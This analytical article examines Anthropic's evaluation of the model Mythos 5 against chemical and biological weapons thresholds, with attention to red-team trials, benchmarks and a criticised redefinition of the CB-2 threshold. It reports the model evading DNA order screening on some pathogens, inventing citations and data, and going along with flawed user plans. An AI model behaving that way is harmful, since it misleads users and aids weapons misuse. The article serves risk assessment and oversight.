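| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Mythos 5 succeeded by at least one measure for two of ten pathogens on SecureBio's test of whether a model can evade DNA order screening. Anthropic had reported seven for Opus 4.8.

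These results probably reflect the tests more than the models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers on the virology tasks and often skipped small steps that earn credit. Anthropic was also not confident that differences on the screening test would carry over to a real attempt.

Anthropic therefore based the CB-1 rating on all the evidence, and said it would classify a model like this as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". In effect, Anthropic now presumes that a new leading Claude model is above the first threshold. It described the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.8 and "low but still not negligible" for Mythos 5, although it called its analysis very similar to the one in its February Risk Report.

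### Trials with specialists and teams

Most of the important evidence about CB-2 came from red-teaming, in which specialists at Anthropic and Deloitte questioned a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards about every stage of weapons development. Experts described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated. Two biologists rated it as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist, and several reviewers said it gave design help that "few people could provide on demand", within the limits of published knowledge.

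They also found serious faults in the model. It invented citations and data, gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions, and presented optimistic plans that reviewers repeatedly made it revise or retract. The outside team noticed that it often detected a scientific flaw planted in a request but carried out the request anyway.

In chemistry, red-teamers rated the model's help at or near specialist level, higher than the typical rating in biology. Anthropic also ran a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group, but three people are too few to estimate the size of the uplift reliably.

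For a trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquiring and producing an agent. Experts found critical gaps in every team's plan.

Those gaps are the most direct evidence that Mythos 5 is below CB-2, because the definition requires a team to be able to do the whole job. But Anthropic doesn't describe any comparison with teams working without the model or with plans by world-leading specialists. If a specialist's plan would also have had critical gaps after the same amount of work, the result is weak evidence about whether the model can replace a specialist.

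### The exercise that pointed towards CB-2

Anthropic's strongest evidence in the other direction came from a harmless task. Each of six PhD biologists worked with an expert in language models to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the relevant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each pair used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours.

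Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. Generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the six pairs were ranked at random, so the result is weak evidence that generalists with the model do better than specialists. But it is evidence against a large specialist advantage.

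The exercise had no pairs working without the model, so it cannot show that Mythos 5 removed an advantage that specialists would otherwise have had. Perhaps specialist knowledge mattered little for this task, or the generalists had better partners. Adding a few pairs without the model would have helped separate these explanations.

In one respect, though, the generalists faced a harder comparison than CB-2 requires. The definition compares a team using the model with a specialist who has only the tools of 2023, but the specialists here also had Mythos 5. Unless the model made the specialists worse, a generalist who matched them would also have matched a specialist without it.

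The expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. The pairs finished in the equivalent of two eight-hour days, about 36 times faster. That speedup is based on the graders' estimates rather than a timed comparison, and nobody tested whether the plans would work.

### Sequence-design tests

For CB-2, Anthropic also used two automated tests developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Both use unpublished data, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

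The RNA test gives a model a set of sequences with measured scores, without an explanation of what the scores represent. The model must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model had eight attempts, with a two-hour limit on its use of tools.

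Mythos 5's average design score was above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. Its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile. Anthropic does not report that Mythos 5 reached the company's higher benchmark, which is an average above the best human's score. The model improved on most measures when Anthropic gave it more time and graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, which suggests that it can build on previous results.

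In the other test, a model predicts which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. The score is the chance that the model ranks a working version above a failed one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Anthropic sometimes added public data from a different type of the virus, which could mislead a model that relied on it too heavily. Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 with reasoning alone and 0.746 when it had this data and a general protein database. Mythos Preview's score fell only from 0.837 to 0.833. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in every condition and stayed stable whatever data it received, which Anthropic interpreted as better scientific judgement.

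These are strong results on narrow tasks. Anthropic says both tests measure skills that are necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biology. Its benchmark on the virus test is easy to pass, since every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards has beaten it. Neither test measures whether a team could complete a weapons project without a specialist.

### Speeding experts up or replacing them

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2, because the model was too weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from critical errors to replace most forms of world-class expertise.

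This is consistent, because helping a specialist is different from replacing one. The distinction matters because only a few hundred people have the scarcest expertise, and most would presumably refuse to make a weapon. A model that replaced them could give many more groups a realistic chance of success, whereas a model that only speeds up their work helps the few groups that have already recruited such an expert.

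A threshold defined by full replacement of a specialist can miss a large increase in risk from partial replacement, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one team has a world-leading specialist and a 2% chance of success, while 50 well-funded teams have no specialist and a 0.1% chance each. A model that triples the first team's chance adds 0.04 expected successes. A model that fully replaces the specialist, giving each of the other teams a 2% chance, adds 0.95, which explains why Anthropic worries most about replacement. But a model that only partly replaces the specialist, giving each of those teams a 0.5% chance, still adds 0.2, five times as much as the first model.

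The judgment that Mythos 5 falls short of replacement is less certain than the distinction itself. Anthropic based it mainly on two weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered genuinely new, and it tended to accept the user's plan, flaws included, instead of challenging it. Reviewers reported similar problems in several separate exercises, so the weaknesses are probably real. But they might not stop the kind of team that CB-2 describes, which has trained biologists who could catch some of the errors. The team also might not need a highly original idea if recombining published ones were enough.

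Anthropic also argued that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes substantial expertise in both science and language models. This is a good reason to expect less uplift for novices, but it is less reassuring at CB-2, because a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates could hire people with both kinds of expertise. Anthropic expected that better software and prompting could reduce some of the faults, including the invented citations.

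Anthropic also listed the fact that it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. This limits the evidence, but the designs might have turned out either better or worse than reviewers thought. A better reason for caution about the high scores is Anthropic's more general observation that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

The evidence better supports the claim that nobody has shown Mythos 5 to be above CB-2 than the claim that the model is below it. Anthropic called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the border. Under its 2025 rule for doubtful cases, Anthropic would have found it hard to avoid treating the model as having crossed the threshold.

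### How CB-2 changed in May 2026

Anthropic introduced the current definition in version 3.3 of its policy, on 26 May 2026. This was two days before it released Opus 4.8 and 14 days before it published its assessment of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains the earlier wording, which had been in force since February.

| | Before version 3.3 | From version 3.3 |
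|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | Significantly helping threat actors to acquire and deploy a weapon | Replacing scarce human expertise across the whole job |
| Example of who receives it | A moderately resourced team with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates |
| Potential harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | None given | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

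Anthropic called the new wording "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It believed that its reasons for placing past models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. But in its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to follow the threat of concern more closely.

*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls "revises" the honest word for the change. It argues that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to cross and weakens the policy, because significant help no longer counts unless it replaces a world-leading specialist. The new wording also assumes that the lack of such a specialist is the barrier that matters, though a project might fail for other reasons.

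"Strictly harder" is a slight overstatement. The new definition covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas the old one required the potential for far greater damage. It also describes a richer team, which needs less help from the model. But the commentary is right about the change that mattered most for Mythos 5. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances would seem to give "significant help", which was the old standard. Anthropic could still have argued that the resulting weapon would not be far worse than COVID-19. But its published case relied mainly on the model's inability to replace experts, an argument that works only under the new wording.

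The timing adds to the problem, because if a company can redefine a threshold as a model approaches it, a "not crossed" finding may reflect the new definition as much as the model's limits. Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5 when it made the change, since the assessment included several exercises with outside experts. It had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 in 2025.

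None of this proves that Anthropic redefined the threshold to keep Mythos 5 below it. Companies learn more about a threat as models improve, and a policy that never changed would keep its early mistakes. Anthropic also printed the old and new wordings side by side and was open about its concerns. It could have removed most of the suspicion by judging Mythos 5 against both definitions, as statistical agencies do when they change how they measure unemployment and publish both the old and new series for a time.

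### Safeguards for a model near the line

Anthropic took more precautions with Mythos 5 than with an ordinary model below CB-2. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict both advanced biological research and weapons-related requests. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead. Vetted scientists can apply for access to the full biological abilities of Mythos 5. These measures are close to what Anthropic promises in its policy for a CB-2 model, so a CB-2 rating might have changed little for the public.

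The rating matters more for security against theft. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 controls, although it recommends roughly RAND's Level 4 security for a CB-2 model. If it had rated Mythos 5 as CB-2, its next Risk Report would have had to discuss whether its security met that standard. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of obtaining the model's abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Such states are among the well-resourced actors the model could help most.

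Anthropic did not believe that states were prioritising such attempts, or that the risk of access was higher than for other companies' public models. It judged, with significant uncertainty, that the overall risk from novel weapons was low but higher than for any of its earlier models. It promised to describe its threat models and safeguards more fully in a later Risk Report.

### Models after Mythos 5

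In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, so the judgement depends partly on whether Anthropic was right about Mythos 5. Anthropic later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

Claude Mythos 5.1 required a new assessment of CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent review of the public evidence, reports that Anthropic again used trials with people and automated tests, and again concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise. The review notes that the decision depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. It found no automated CB-2 test newer than the RNA task, which it dates to the Opus 4.8 release in May. However, Anthropic's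 report on Opus 4.8 shows that earlier models had taken the same test.

Human trials suit CB-2 better than automated tests do because the threshold concerns what a team can do. But Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 depended heavily on five teams, six pairs of scientists and the opinions of red-teamers. Larger trials that included teams without the model would make it easier to tell whether the next model replaces specialists or only helps them work faster.
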